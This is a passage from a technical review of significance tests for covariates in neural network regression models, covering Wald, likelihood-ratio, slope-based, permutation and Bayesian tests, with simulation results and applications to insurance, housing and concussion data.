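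According to the first theorem, if the average outcome depends on the covariates in any way, the best-fitting network's predictions do too. The result holds for any number of hidden layers and nodes if the activation function is S-shaped, the output is linear and the covariates have a continuous distribution. It also holds for the ReLU activation function, $\max(0,z)$, if the last hidden layer has at least two nodes. The proof shows that some straight boundary divides the covariate space into two parts with different average outcomes. A hidden node with very large weights approximates a step at that boundary, and the output weight and intercept set the heights on either side.

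The second theorem concerns smooth models that are identifiable at a parameter value where the prediction is constant. Identifiable means the information matrix is invertible and functions close to the constant have parameters close to that value. Under two further technical conditions, every such model has some outcome that depends on the covariates but whose best fit is the constant. For example, if $y=x^2$ and $x$ is symmetric around zero, the best straight-line fit is flat. Logistic regression fails similarly when the probability of an event is one half plus a small, symmetric function of $x$.

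Together, the theorems imply that a smooth model can't both be identifiable at a constant prediction and always detect some dependence. Renaming or rearranging a network's parameters therefore wouldn't remove the problem unless it also made the network less flexible. But both theorems compare the best fit with a constant prediction, which ignores every covariate, so they don't show that a test of one covariate must fail when others have effects.

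### Likelihood ratios with too many nodes

A likelihood-ratio test, an alternative to the Wald test, compares the log-likelihoods of a larger and a smaller model. In ordinary models, twice the gain in log-likelihood from unnecessary parameters follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, and its typical size doesn't depend on the number of records, $n$. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, proved that this is not true of networks with too many hidden nodes. As $n$ grows, the probability that the gain over the true function exceeds any fixed limit approaches one. With two or more redundant nodes, the gain can grow at least in proportion to $\log n$.

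A redundant node can fit noise in many places. Fukumizu studied networks with a single input, where one extra node can form a steep step at any point and two can form a narrow bump over any interval. Bumps over separate intervals give nearly independent chances to match the noise, and the maximum likelihood fit uses the best of them. The largest of $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$, and a larger sample leaves room for more bumps. With enough data, a test with a fixed threshold would therefore almost always favour the extra node.

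Steep steps require very large weights. *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (Rynkiewicz, 2018) showed that the gain stays bounded in probability if all the weights lie within fixed limits and no node's incoming or outgoing weights come too close to zero. Twice the gain then converges to the largest squared value of a Gaussian process, a collection of correlated normal variables, one for each direction in which the extra nodes can change the function. The 2013 paper extends this kind of result to least squares without normally distributed noise.

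This limit is generally not chi-squared. It depends on the true function and the distribution of the covariates, so standard tables do not provide a threshold. Keeping the weights small reduces the problem but doesn't make the usual p-values correct.

### How often the Wald test errs

McInerney and Burke used simulation to estimate the error rate of a covariate's Wald test in samples of realistic size, which these theorems do not give. They generated six covariates from a standard normal distribution and an outcome from a network with two, four or six hidden nodes. Three or five of the covariates had an effect. For each combination, they created 1,000 datasets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. They fitted a network with the true number of hidden nodes to each dataset, from ten random starting points and with a ridge penalty of 0.01.

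The table shows how often the joint 5% test rejected for an irrelevant covariate, $x_1$ (type I error), and for a covariate with a weak effect, $x_2$ (power).

| Covariates with an effect | Hidden nodes | Type I error, n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | Power, n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
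| 5 | 4 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.851 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.489 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

If the true error rate were 0.05, estimates from 1,000 datasets would usually fall between about 0.036 and 0.064. Except in the last row, all the error rates are in this range or just below it. The test seems to reject slightly too rarely with three effective covariates and four nodes, where the rates for the three irrelevant covariates average 0.039.

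In the last row, the test found an effect of the irrelevant covariate $x_1$ in 49% of samples with 500 observations and 30% of those with 2,000. The rates for the two other irrelevant covariates were similar, at 45.3% and 45.4% with 500 observations and 36.5% and 34.0% with 2,000. Most of the improvement came between 500 and 1,000 observations. The high power in this row has little value, because the test also rejects so often when there is no effect.

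In another experiment, with two and four hidden nodes, McInerney and Burke gave $x_2$ the same weight to every node and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The joint test's power rose towards one much faster than the single-weight test's, and both rose more slowly with four nodes than with two. When the weight was zero, the rejection rate was about 5%, except in the smaller samples when the hidden nodes outnumbered the effective covariates. With that weight at zero, the three-covariate design has only two effective covariates for four nodes, so the test may fail with fewer than six nodes.

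The single-weight test had a type I error rate between 0.041 and 0.068 outside the failing setting. In that setting, it fell from 0.194 to 0.147 and then to 0.128 as the sample grew. Its reported power is harder to interpret. With two nodes, five effective covariates and 500 observations, one of the weights for $x_2$ is −0.27, with a standard error of 0.06. An estimate that is typically more than four standard errors from zero should almost always be significant, but the reported rejection rate is 0.58.

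The confidence intervals follow the same pattern as the tests. With five effective covariates and six nodes, 95% intervals for the weights covered the true values in 88% to 95% of samples of size 500, and in 93% to 97% of samples of size 2,000. With three effective covariates and six nodes, the intervals for the six output weights covered the true values in only 41% to 64% of the largest samples. Part of this shortfall may come from the difficulty of matching fitted nodes to true ones. That difficulty can't explain the joint test's false positives, because the joint test doesn't require matching.

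### Why one setting failed

McInerney and Burke attribute the failure to having fewer effective covariates than hidden nodes. However, the error rate stayed near 0.05 in two other rows of their table that fit this description, one with three covariates and four nodes and the other with five covariates and six nodes.

They recommend a hidden layer no larger than the input layer. The failing network follows this advice, with six inputs and six hidden nodes. A stricter rule would compare the number of hidden nodes with the number of effective covariates, but an analyst who already knew that number would need the test less.

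The true weights, which McInerney and Burke list in an appendix, suggest another explanation. These are the weights of the first and last hidden nodes when five covariates have an effect:

| Node | Intercept | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $x_6$ | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.77 | −0.14 | −0.56 | 2.24 | −2.52 | −2.52 | 1.37 |
| 6 | −1.82 | 0.20 | −0.39 | −1.92 | −2.78 | −2.38 | 2.98 |

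The two nodes differ mainly in the weight of $x_4$. The failing design sets the weights of $x_3$ and $x_4$ to zero and keeps the others the same. If the covariates are independent, this raises the correlation between the two nodes' weighted sums from 0.50 to 0.99. The nodes become near-duplicates, which almost meets Sussmann's second condition.

The fitted weights are consistent with this. The true output weight of node 6 is 2.98, but the average estimate was between 4.19 and 4.29 at every sample size, close to 4.35, the sum of the two nodes' output weights. Training apparently tended to merge the two nodes into one, which left a spare node that could fit noise, including chance patterns in $x_1$.

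If this explanation is right, counting nodes and covariates is only a rough guide to whether weight tests will fail. With fewer effective covariates, hidden nodes have fewer ways to differ, so near-duplicates are more likely but not certain. McInerney and Burke used one fixed set of weights for each design, so their results can't show how common the problem would be with other weights.

### The ridge penalty does not repair the p-value

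A Wald test needs a positive-definite covariance matrix, which ensures that every combination of weights has a positive variance. McInerney and Burke ran a preliminary simulation with three effective covariates and six nodes. Without a penalty, only 44.5% of datasets with 1,000 observations gave a positive-definite matrix, and the share fell to 34.1% with 5,000 observations. With a penalty of 0.01, the shares were 98.0% and 98.7%.

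So the penalty nearly always makes the calculation possible. But in the same setting, with the same penalty and 1,000 observations, the joint test rejected the null hypothesis for an irrelevant covariate 32% of the time.

The sandwich formula from the previous section helps to explain why. In a direction where the data contain information $i$, it gives a variance of

$$
\frac{i}{(i+2\lambda)^2}.
$$

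Without a penalty, information of 0.0001 gives a standard error of 100. With $\lambda=0.01$, the standard error is about 0.5, and it approaches zero as the information vanishes. The formula implies that the weight varies little between samples because the penalty fixes it. That would be reasonable if the log-likelihood had a single, regular peak, but in a network with a redundant node, training can settle on quite different weights for different samples.

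In simulations of the failing setting with 500 observations, the estimates of one truly zero weight had a standard deviation of 1.42 across samples, but the standard error formula gave 0.40 on average. With 2,000 observations, the figures were 0.96 and 0.24. Because the standard errors are about four times too small, the test finds the zero weight significant too often.

McInerney and Burke suggest that users check whether the information matrix is positive definite and simplify the network if it isn't. A failed check is a useful warning, but passing it gives little reassurance, because nearly all the penalised fits in the setting where the test failed produced a valid covariance matrix. Refitting without the penalty would be a more sensitive check. At 1,000 observations, it would flag more than half of the datasets in that setting, but also about 15% of those with five effective covariates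 and six nodes, where the test worked well.

### Choosing the number of nodes

The best protection against redundant nodes is to leave them out. MacKenzie (2023), in *FeedForward Neural Nets as Statistical Models*, describes a 2022 talk in which McInerney made this case, noting that redundant nodes often make the information matrix singular. The talk proposed choosing the network with the Bayesian information criterion:

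$$
\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+(K+1)\log n .
$$

Here $K$ is the number of weights and intercepts, the extra 1 is for the noise variance, and a lower BIC is better. In the insurance data, another hidden node adds ten parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by at least 36 to lower the BIC. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces $\log n$ with 2, so a rise of 10 would be enough.

The usual proof that the BIC finds the true model in large samples requires an invertible information matrix, which networks with redundant nodes don't have. Rynkiewicz (2008) proved the result for networks whose weights have fixed limits, in *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*. With these limits, the gain in fit from redundant nodes stays bounded while the penalty grows with $\log n$, so the BIC selects the true number of nodes with a probability that approaches one. With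 unlimited weights, the gain can grow as fast as $\log n$, and the BIC is no longer guaranteed to select the true number.

McInerney and Burke's *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022; published in *Statistical Modelling* in 2025) bases a search procedure on the criterion. The search starts with all the covariates and finds the number of hidden nodes with the lowest BIC. It then removes covariates one at a time for as long as this lowers the BIC. Finally, it alternates between adding or removing a node and adding or removing a covariate until neither lowers the BIC.

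They tested the procedure on data from a network with three hidden nodes and three relevant covariates, to which they added ten irrelevant ones. It recovered exactly the right nodes and covariates in 43% of 1,000 datasets with 250 observations, 85% with 500 and 99% with 1,000. When the search began with the covariates instead of the nodes, these shares fell to 3%, 43% and 76%.

Machine learning practitioners more often choose a network by its prediction error on held-out data. With that criterion, the same search found the true network in at most 1% of datasets. The networks it chose typically had 27 to 37 parameters, compared with 16 in the true network, and predicted new data no better than the networks chosen by BIC. With the AIC, the search never found the true network.

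Real data do not come from a neural network, so McInerney and Burke also generated outcomes from an equation with a linear term, a squared term and a product of three covariates. The procedure found the correct five covariates out of ten in 2% of datasets with 250 observations, 50% with 500 and 93% with 1,000. In small samples, the main error with the BIC was leaving out relevant covariates, and only 53% of them were kept at 250 observations.

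Cross-validation had favoured two hidden nodes for the insurance data, but McInerney and Burke also ran the joint tests with three, four and five. BMI, children and smoking were significant at the 5% level every time. Age was significant with two, three and five nodes, but not with four.

Age is one of the strongest effects in the linear model, so the four-node result is almost certainly a false negative. A redundant node is a plausible cause, since it can inflate standard errors as well as shrink them. McInerney and Burke observe that none of these networks had more than three hidden nodes that were significant in the single-weight tests, and take this as further support for a small network. That evidence is only suggestive, because testing whether an output weight is zero has the flaw that Chatterjee and Sudijono describe. If the weight is zero, the node's incoming weights are not identifiable.

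### Testing after choosing

Any such choice affects later p-values if the analyst makes it using the same data. The effect is easiest to calculate when the BIC has selected the covariates. In a network with two hidden nodes and 1,338 records, each covariate adds two parameters and increases the penalty by 14.4, so it is kept only if it raises twice the log-likelihood by more than that. This threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0007 with two degrees of freedom. Wald and likelihood-ratio tests usually agree in large samples, so almost every retained covariate will look highly significant, including any irrelevant one kept by chance.

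In the three-node simulation, model selection kept 13% of the irrelevant covariates at 250 observations, 4% at 500 and almost none at 1,000. Under the chi-squared approximation, it should have kept fewer than 0.1% at 250. The excess is probably due to the small sample, hidden layers of the wrong size and searches that missed the best weights. Calculating a p-value afterwards would not reveal any of these mistakes, because it would repeat the comparison used to keep the covariate.

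This problem affects the insurance analysis less because McInerney and Burke kept all the covariates and chose only the number of nodes, using a criterion that doesn't directly depend on any covariate's p-value. An analyst who tried two to five nodes and reported the network in which age was significant would introduce a much larger bias. The Wald simulations don't measure either bias, since every fitted network had the true number of nodes.

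Choosing the network on one half of the records and testing on the other half removes the bias from selection. But it would leave 669 records for the insurance tests, making standard errors about 41% larger, and the tests would still fail if the chosen network had a redundant node. Tests of the fitted function instead of its weights avoid this last problem, because equivalent weights all give the same function.

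## Testing the slope of the fitted function

In a linear regression, the coefficient for age is the slope of the prediction in age, and it is the same for everyone. A network's prediction also has a slope in age, but it differs from person to person. An analyst can calculate this slope for every record and test whether all the slopes are zero. This hypothesis still makes sense when a hidden node is redundant. It is hard to determine the null distribution, which describes how large the slopes of an irrelevant covariate would be by chance. In one simulation, two approximations of this distribution gave false-positive rates of 35% and 0% for the same test.

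### The average squared slope

For a network with one hidden layer and a continuous outcome, the slope in covariate $j$ at record $i$ is

$$
\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NN}(x_i,\theta)}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\gamma_k\,\omega_{jk}\,\phi_h'(z_{ik}),
$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the weighted sum going into hidden node $k$ and $\phi_h'$ is the slope of the node's S-shaped curve at that point. Swapping two nodes only reorders the terms, and if two nodes are duplicates, the slope depends only on the sum of their output weights.

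Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, square these slopes and average them over the records:

$$
\hat\lambda_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NN}(x_i,\theta)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2 .
$$

This statistic estimates $\lambda_j$, the average squared slope of the regression function. The null hypothesis is $\lambda_j=0$, which means that the regression function is flat in covariate $j$ everywhere. Without the squares, positive and negative slopes could cancel. For example, the slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which averages to zero when $x$ is symmetric around zero, even though the function depends on $x$. Squaring also discards the direction of the effect. If the regression function is linear, $\lambda_j$ is the squared coefficient, and the null hypothesis is the same one tested in an ordinary regression table.

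The statistic depends on the covariate's units. Measuring age in months instead of years divides it by 144, so comparisons between covariates make sense only after rescaling. The theory also assumes that the covariates have a continuous distribution, which excludes smoking, sex and region in the insurance data. For these, a difference between two predictions would be more natural than a slope.

Horel and Giesecke review several forerunners of this idea. In 1997, Jeffrey Racine proposed a slope-based test for kernel regression, another flexible method. In 2001, Halbert White and Racine derived the large-sample distributions of two statistics for testing a network's covariates, and estimated those distributions with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data. In 2002, Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed a randomisation test for a measure of importance built from a network's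 weights. The identifiability problem also affects this measure, since equivalent networks can give it different values.

### Checking the statistic by hand

Horel and Giesecke generated 100,000 records with eight independent covariates, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome

$$
Y=8+X_1^2+X_2X_3+\cos X_4+e^{X_5X_6}+0.1X_7+\varepsilon .
$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and $X_8$ had no effect. The fitted network had 25 hidden nodes, a number chosen by comparing errors on separate validation data.

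The true value of $\lambda_j$, the average squared slope in $X_j$, follows from calculus. The slope in $X_1$ is $2X_1$, and the average of $X_1^2$ is 1/3, so $\lambda_1 = 4/3$. The slope in $X_2$ is $X_3$, whose average square is also 1/3, so $\lambda_2 = 1/3$. The slope in $X_7$ is always 0.1, so $\lambda_7 = 0.01$. The table compares the exact values with those of the fitted network.

| Covariate | Term | Exact value | Fitted network |
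|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $X_1^2$ | 1.333 | 1.31 |
| $X_2$ | $X_2X_3$ | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| $X_3$ | $X_2X_3$ | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| $X_4$ | $\cos X_4$ | 0.273 | 0.267 |
| $X_5$ | $e^{X_5X_6}$ | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| $X_6$ | $e^{X_5X_6}$ | 0.487 | 0.479 |
| $X_7$ | $0.1X_7$ | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| $X_8$ | none | 0 | 0.0000042 |

The fitted values are all within about 2% of the exact ones, except the tiny value for $X_8$. But the data were unusually favourable, because even the weakest real effect, that of $X_7$, produces about 33 times as much variance as the noise.

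Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a function changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it adds a slope that varies between −1 and 1, with an average square of about 0.5, which would exceed the statistic for $X_2$. *NeuralSens* (2020), which describes software for this kind of analysis, says the slopes will be the same however the network was trained, as long as it predicts precisely enough, but this is not true in general. A slope test therefore has to assume that the regression function and the network are reasonably smooth.

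### A null distribution for a growing network

A Wald test assumes that a network of fixed size can reproduce the regression function exactly. Horel and Giesecke instead let the number of hidden nodes grow with the sample size. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so in the limit their test applies to the regression function itself. With eight covariates, their growth condition allows about three times as many hidden nodes when the sample is ten times as large.

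This flexibility slows learning. The typical error of the fitted function shrinks in proportion to $1/r_n$, where

$$
r_n=\left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right)^{\frac{d+1}{2(2d+1)}}
$$

and $d$ is the number of covariates. With eight covariates the exponent is about 0.26, compared with 0.5 for a regression coefficient. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes about 14 times as many records instead of four.

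Squaring makes the null distribution unusual. If an estimated slope is $\beta$ plus an error $e$, its square is $\beta^2+2\beta e+e^2$. When $\beta$ is far from zero, the middle term dominates the error, and the square is roughly normal if $e$ is. When $\beta=0$, only $e^2$ remains, which can't be negative and isn't normal. For an irrelevant covariate, $\hat\lambda_j$ is therefore an average of squared errors, and Horel and Giesecke show that

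$$
r_n^2\,\hat\lambda_j\;\to\;\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial h^*(X)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right].
$$

Here $h^*$ is a random function, and the average is over the covariates $X$. Intuitively, every sufficiently smooth function receives a random score for how well it happens to match the noise, and $h^*$ is the function with the highest score.

The result requires a single hidden layer, S-shaped activation functions, bounded weights and a training procedure that comes close to the best fit. The fitted network must also nearly maximise the random part of the training criterion, which is the criterion minus its expected value. Least squares maximises the whole criterion, and the expected value pulls the fit towards the true function. Good training therefore doesn't guarantee this last condition, so the proof assumes it.

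### Two approximations and two verdicts

A test based on the limit requires its 95% quantile, the value that the limit exceeds 5% of the time. Horel and Giesecke calculate this quantile in two ways.

The series method writes $h^*$ as a sum of simple waves. For independent, uniform covariates these are products of sines and cosines, and the limit becomes

$$
\frac{B^2}{\sum_i \chi_i^2/d_i^2}\;\sum_i\frac{\alpha_{ij}^2}{d_i^4}\,\chi_i^2 .
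$$

The $\chi_i^2$ are independent chi-squared draws. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ reflects how steep wave $i$ is in covariate $j$. Waves that oscillate faster have a larger $d_i$ and so contribute less to the sum. Horel and Giesecke cut off the sum at order four and drew 10,000 values.

The constant $B$ is an upper limit on the combined size of the regression function and its derivatives, which for eight covariates includes derivatives up to the sixth order. Nobody knows this limit in practice. If the chosen $B$ is too small, the theory does not cover the true function, and if it is too large, the threshold is too high and the test loses power.

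Horel and Giesecke estimate $B$ by adding several covariates of pure noise and fitting a network to the enlarged data. The statistics of the noise covariates measure how large slopes are by chance. Horel and Giesecke compare these statistics with draws for $B=1$ to get the scale, using the largest noise statistic instead of the average as a precaution. The threshold can adapt to noisier data only through this estimate of $B$, because the formula above doesn't contain the variance of the outcome's noise.

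The discretisation method replaces the set of all smooth functions with 500 networks with random weights. It gives each network a random score and takes the average squared slope of the highest-scoring network as one draw from the null distribution. Horel and Giesecke repeat this 10,000 times. They treat the 500 scores as independent, although the theory requires similar functions to have correlated scores.

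In all 250 simulated datasets, both versions of the test rejected the null hypothesis for all seven relevant covariates. For the irrelevant $X_8$, the series version rejected it in 35% of the datasets and the discretised version in none. An ordinary t-test in a linear regression rejected it for $X_8$ in 4% of the datasets, but reliably detected only $X_7$, because the other six effects have an average slope of zero.

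Horel and Giesecke suggest that the series version may underestimate how much the statistic varies in a finite sample. The estimate of $B$ may also contribute to the 35% rate. $X_8$ has the same distribution as the added noise, so if there are five noise covariates, it should have the largest statistic in only one dataset out of six. The 35% rate is hard to explain if they added several noise covariates and estimated $B$ afresh for each dataset, but they don't say whether they did.

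They describe the discretised version as having "perfect power and size". With a true error rate of 5%, however, the chance of no rejections in 250 datasets would be about three in a million, so the threshold was evidently much too high for a 5% test. A rough calculation from their settings explains why this did no visible harm. The random networks have an average squared slope of about 0.007, and $r_n^2$ is about 122, so the approximation predicts a typical statistic of about 0.00006 for an irrelevant covariate. The fitted value for $X_8$ was more than ten times smaller than this, and the weakest real effect, at 0.01, was more than 100 times larger, so many different thresholds would have separated the two.

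The threshold would matter if the effects were weaker or the noise were greater. Doubling the output weights of the random networks would quadruple the threshold, so the choice of random weights has in effect replaced the choice of $B$.

Horel and Giesecke also repeated the discretised test with correlated covariates, and it rejected the null hypothesis for $X_8$ in 0.4% of datasets. But they correlated only relevant covariates with one another and left $X_8$ independent of the rest, so the simulation doesn't cover the more worrying case of an irrelevant covariate that is correlated with a relevant one.

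### House prices and stock returns

Horel and Giesecke applied the discretised test to 76,247 housing sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. The outcome was the logarithm of the sale price, and the 68 covariates described the house, its mortgage and taxes, and economic conditions. They scaled every variable to a variance of one and fitted a network with 150 hidden nodes to 70% of the sales.

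All covariates were significant at the 5% level except four measures of changes in median prices, which had statistics below 0.00005. The previous sale price (1.640), the area of the land (1.615) and the month of sale (1.340) had the largest statistics. The floor area of the house ranked tenth, with 0.057.

A high rank means that the fitted function is steep in a covariate, not that the covariate explains much of the variation in prices. If the slope in the month of sale were constant, with a square of 1.34, the month alone would produce more variance than the scaled log price has. The slope must therefore change sign or be steep only in places, or other covariates must offset its effect. With so many records, a covariate can also be statistically significant but have little practical effect.

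*Asset Pricing with Neural Networks* (Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin, 2020) extended the test to networks with several hidden layers. The theory requires bounded weights and smooth activation functions, which excludes the popular ReLU. The paper tested about 800 possible predictors of the extra return that investors earn on shares. Only a small number of company characteristics were significant, and none of the macroeconomic predictors was significant at the 1% level, so a slope test doesn't always find nearly everything significant. However, the theory assumes independent records, and financial returns from the same period tend to move together. *Scale-Insensitive Neural Network Significance Tests* (Fallahgoul, 2025) revised the theory to bring its assumptions closer to current deep learning practice.

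### Shuffling a covariate and retraining

Noise covariates supply only the scale of Horel and Giesecke's series threshold. Mandel and Barnett (2024), in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, use artificial noise to construct the whole null distribution. Their association test has the same null hypothesis and the same statistic, the average squared slope, and works as follows:

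1. Train a network on the data and calculate the statistic $T$ for covariate $j$.
2. Shuffle the values of covariate $j$ among the records, leaving the outcome and all other covariates in place.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and calculate its statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled statistics that are at least as large as $T$.

The shuffled covariate has the same values as before but no connection to the outcome, so its slopes are due to chance. The test needs no constant $B$ and works with any number of hidden layers. But with 500 shuffles, testing one covariate means training 501 networks.

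Mandel and Barnett considered an asymptotic test, which would be much faster for large networks, but saw several obstacles. Many theoretical results require training to find the best possible weights, which analysts can rarely guarantee or check. Stochastic training can also give different slopes in two runs on the same data, and a variance formula would have to include this variation. The formula would also rely on linear approximations to non-linear functions, and the error in these is hard to quantify. A permutation test accounts for the randomness of training because it applies the same training procedure to every shuffled dataset.

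In simulations with 500 records and independent covariates, the test falsely rejected the null hypothesis for networks with one hidden layer in 3.0% of datasets when the true effects were linear and in 2.6% when they were smooth curves. With two hidden layers, the rates were 5.6% and 2.4%. For weak linear effects, the test had slightly less power than a linear or additive model. For smooth curves, the test and the additive model kept high power, while the linear model lost most of its power.

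The test did much better than both alternatives in a third setting, where covariates acted through products such as $x_3x_4$, which had an effect only when negative. The additive model had no terms for such interactions, so this comparison mainly shows the benefit of modelling them. Mandel and Barnett also report type I error rates of 2.8% and 2.6% for $x_4$ in this setting. As they describe the simulation, though, they removed one product containing $x_4$ but left another. Unless the description contains a mistake, $x_4$ still had an effect, so these figures are not type I error rates.

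### When covariates are correlated

Shuffling a covariate breaks its connection to the other covariates as well as to the outcome. Mandel and Barnett measured the consequences by simulating 300 datasets for each setting. Each dataset had eight covariates, the first of which had no effect, with correlations copied from real concussion questionnaires.

| Average correlation between covariates | Type I error of the 5% test |
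|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 |

A similar problem would arise in linear regression. When covariates are correlated, their separate effects can't be estimated precisely, and an irrelevant covariate can receive a fairly large coefficient by chance. Shuffling that covariate removes its correlation with the others, so its coefficient is usually smaller. If all pairs of eight covariates had a correlation of 0.6, shuffling would understate the standard error by about a third, and a 5% test would reject about 19% of the time. The network's rejection rate of 32% is higher still, perhaps partly because the penalty on large weights tends to spread a relevant covariate's effect over others correlated with it.

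Mandel and Barnett therefore recommend the test only when the covariates are close to independent. At a minimum, the tested covariate should be uncorrelated with the others, though the others may be correlated with each other. Few observational datasets meet this condition for every covariate.

### Testing for a curve

Mandel and Barnett's other test is for non-linear effects. Its null hypothesis is that the slope in covariate $j$ is the same everywhere. The procedure calculates the slope at each record, subtracts the average slope, and fits a smooth curve to the differences. The test statistic is the mean of the curve's squared coefficients. If the effect is linear, the differences are only noise and the curve is nearly flat.

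Mandel and Barnett shuffle residuals rather than the covariate itself, because the null hypothesis allows a linear effect. They first fit a generalised additive model in which covariate $j$ has a straight-line effect and the others have curved effects. They then shuffle this model's residuals (the outcomes minus the predictions) and add them back to the predictions. The new outcomes have a linear effect of covariate $j$ by construction. A network trained on them gives one value of the statistic under the null hypothesis, and many repetitions give the p-value.

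They tested this on 300 simulated datasets of 500 records, with five independent covariates and 500 shuffles for each test.

| Type of effect | Share of datasets with a rejection |
|---|---|
| Linear, $-0.2x$ | 0.05 |
| Quadratic, $0.2x^2$ | 1.00 |
| Cubic, $-0.2x^3$ | 1.00 |
| Wave, $0.2\sin(2x)$ | 0.86 |
| Kink, $-0.2\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.94 |

The test kept its 5% error rate for the linear effect and detected most of the others, including a kink that the additive model can only approximate. The simulation included no interactions between covariates. An ordinary additive model leaves interactions out, so the artificial outcomes would lack them too. Mandel and Barnett advise adding known interactions between the covariates that are not under test.

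A covariate with no effect also has a constant slope (zero), so a large p-value from the non-linearity test can mean either a linear effect or no effect. Telling them apart requires the association test.

### Concussion symptoms

Mandel and Barnett applied both tests to 544 records from a study of teenagers with and without concussion. One network predicted how many of 22 symptoms a person had, and the other predicted the total score on a different symptom questionnaire.

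| Covariate | Non-linearity p-value | Association p-value |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the number of symptoms* | | |
| Symptom severity | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Delayed word memory | 0.298 | 0.702 |
| Emotional symptom score | 0.912 | < 0.001 |
| Age | 0.350 | 0.428 |
| *Predicting the total symptom score* | | |
| Headache | 0.642 | < 0.001 |
| Dizziness | 0.158 | < 0.001 |
| Speed of pupil constriction | 0.442 | 0.100 |
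| Time for pupil to widen again | 0.600 | 0.442 |

Headache and dizziness are items that make up the total score, so their effects are real and linear by construction, which matches the test results. Symptom severity and the number of symptoms come from the same 22 questions, but severity can keep rising after the number has levelled off, which explains the curve.

The result for the emotional symptom score is less reliable. The score probably overlaps with symptom severity, which is in the same network, and the association test rejects the null hypothesis too often when covariates are correlated. In the simulation with 32% false positives, the covariate correlations came from the same questionnaire as the emotional symptom score.

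Mandel and Barnett also tested five genes in 2,890 people, 1,760 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The same two genes, SNCA and PLXNA4, were significant in the network, a linear model and an additive model, so the network added little there.

### Likelihood-ratio and Bayesian versions

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks*, object that the threshold for Horel and Giesecke's test is hard to obtain because the test's null distribution is complex. They test the same hypothesis by comparing the squared error of a network with that of another whose slopes in the tested covariates are zero. They derive a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose threshold would be easy to look up. But their derivation uses a first-order approximation to the average squared slope and divides by the size of the first-order term, which corresponds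 to $2\beta e$ in the earlier example and is zero when the null hypothesis is true. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't clearly cover the case that determines the type I error.

*Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Liu, 2019) uses the squared slope in a Bayesian analysis. The analysis starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it with the data. The updated distribution, called the posterior, describes many plausible networks instead of one. Calculating the average squared slope for each network gives a distribution for $\lambda_j$, and the middle 95% of it is a credible interval.

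An average of squares is always positive, so this interval would never include zero, even for an irrelevant covariate. Liu subtracts an estimate of the upward bias and selects a covariate if the corrected interval excludes zero. According to Liu's theorem, the corrected posterior becomes normal in large samples, and the 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. But for an irrelevant covariate, the variance in the theorem is zero, so the normal approximation doesn't give a usable false-positive rate. Liu used simulations to check the spread and shape of the posterior, but did not report how often intervals for irrelevant covariates included zero.

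Liu also compared how well the method and others found five relevant covariates among 25, 75 or 200. The F1 score combines the share of selected covariates that are relevant with the share of relevant covariates that are selected, and equals 1 for a perfect selection. With 200 covariates and 500 records, Liu's method scored 0.92, the best linear method 0.87, the best random forest method 0.70, and two methods based on a network's input weights 0.67 and 0.57. With only 25 covariates, several simpler methods did as well or better. Each score is an average over 20 datasets. A small network generated the data, which suits a method based on networks. Liu also assumed a known noise variance, and noted that the sampling the method requires can be infeasible for large datasets.

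*Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes a covariate's overall significance from its significance for an individual record. In Horel and Giesecke's simulation, for example, $X_1$ matters overall, but the slope of $X_1^2$ is zero for a record with $X_1=0$. On data from randomly generated networks, the paper's Bayesian test separated relevant from irrelevant covariates perfectly, while three classical tests did not.

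*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a network loses without a covariate, rather than using slopes.

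## Testing how much accuracy is lost without a covariate

An analyst can test whether a network needs a covariate by training it again without that covariate and measuring how much worse it predicts. This works with any number of hidden layers. It also suits yes-or-no covariates such as smoking, for which slopes make little sense, and the result does not depend on the covariate's units. However, removing a covariate with a strong effect may barely reduce accuracy if other covariates carry similar information. The usual confidence interval is also invalid when the true loss of accuracy is zero, which is the null hypothesis of a significance test.

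### Importance as a rise in error

Let $f_0(X)$ be the regression function, and let $f_{0,-j}(X_{-j})$ be the average response given every covariate except $j$. With squared error, the importance of covariate $j$ is

$$
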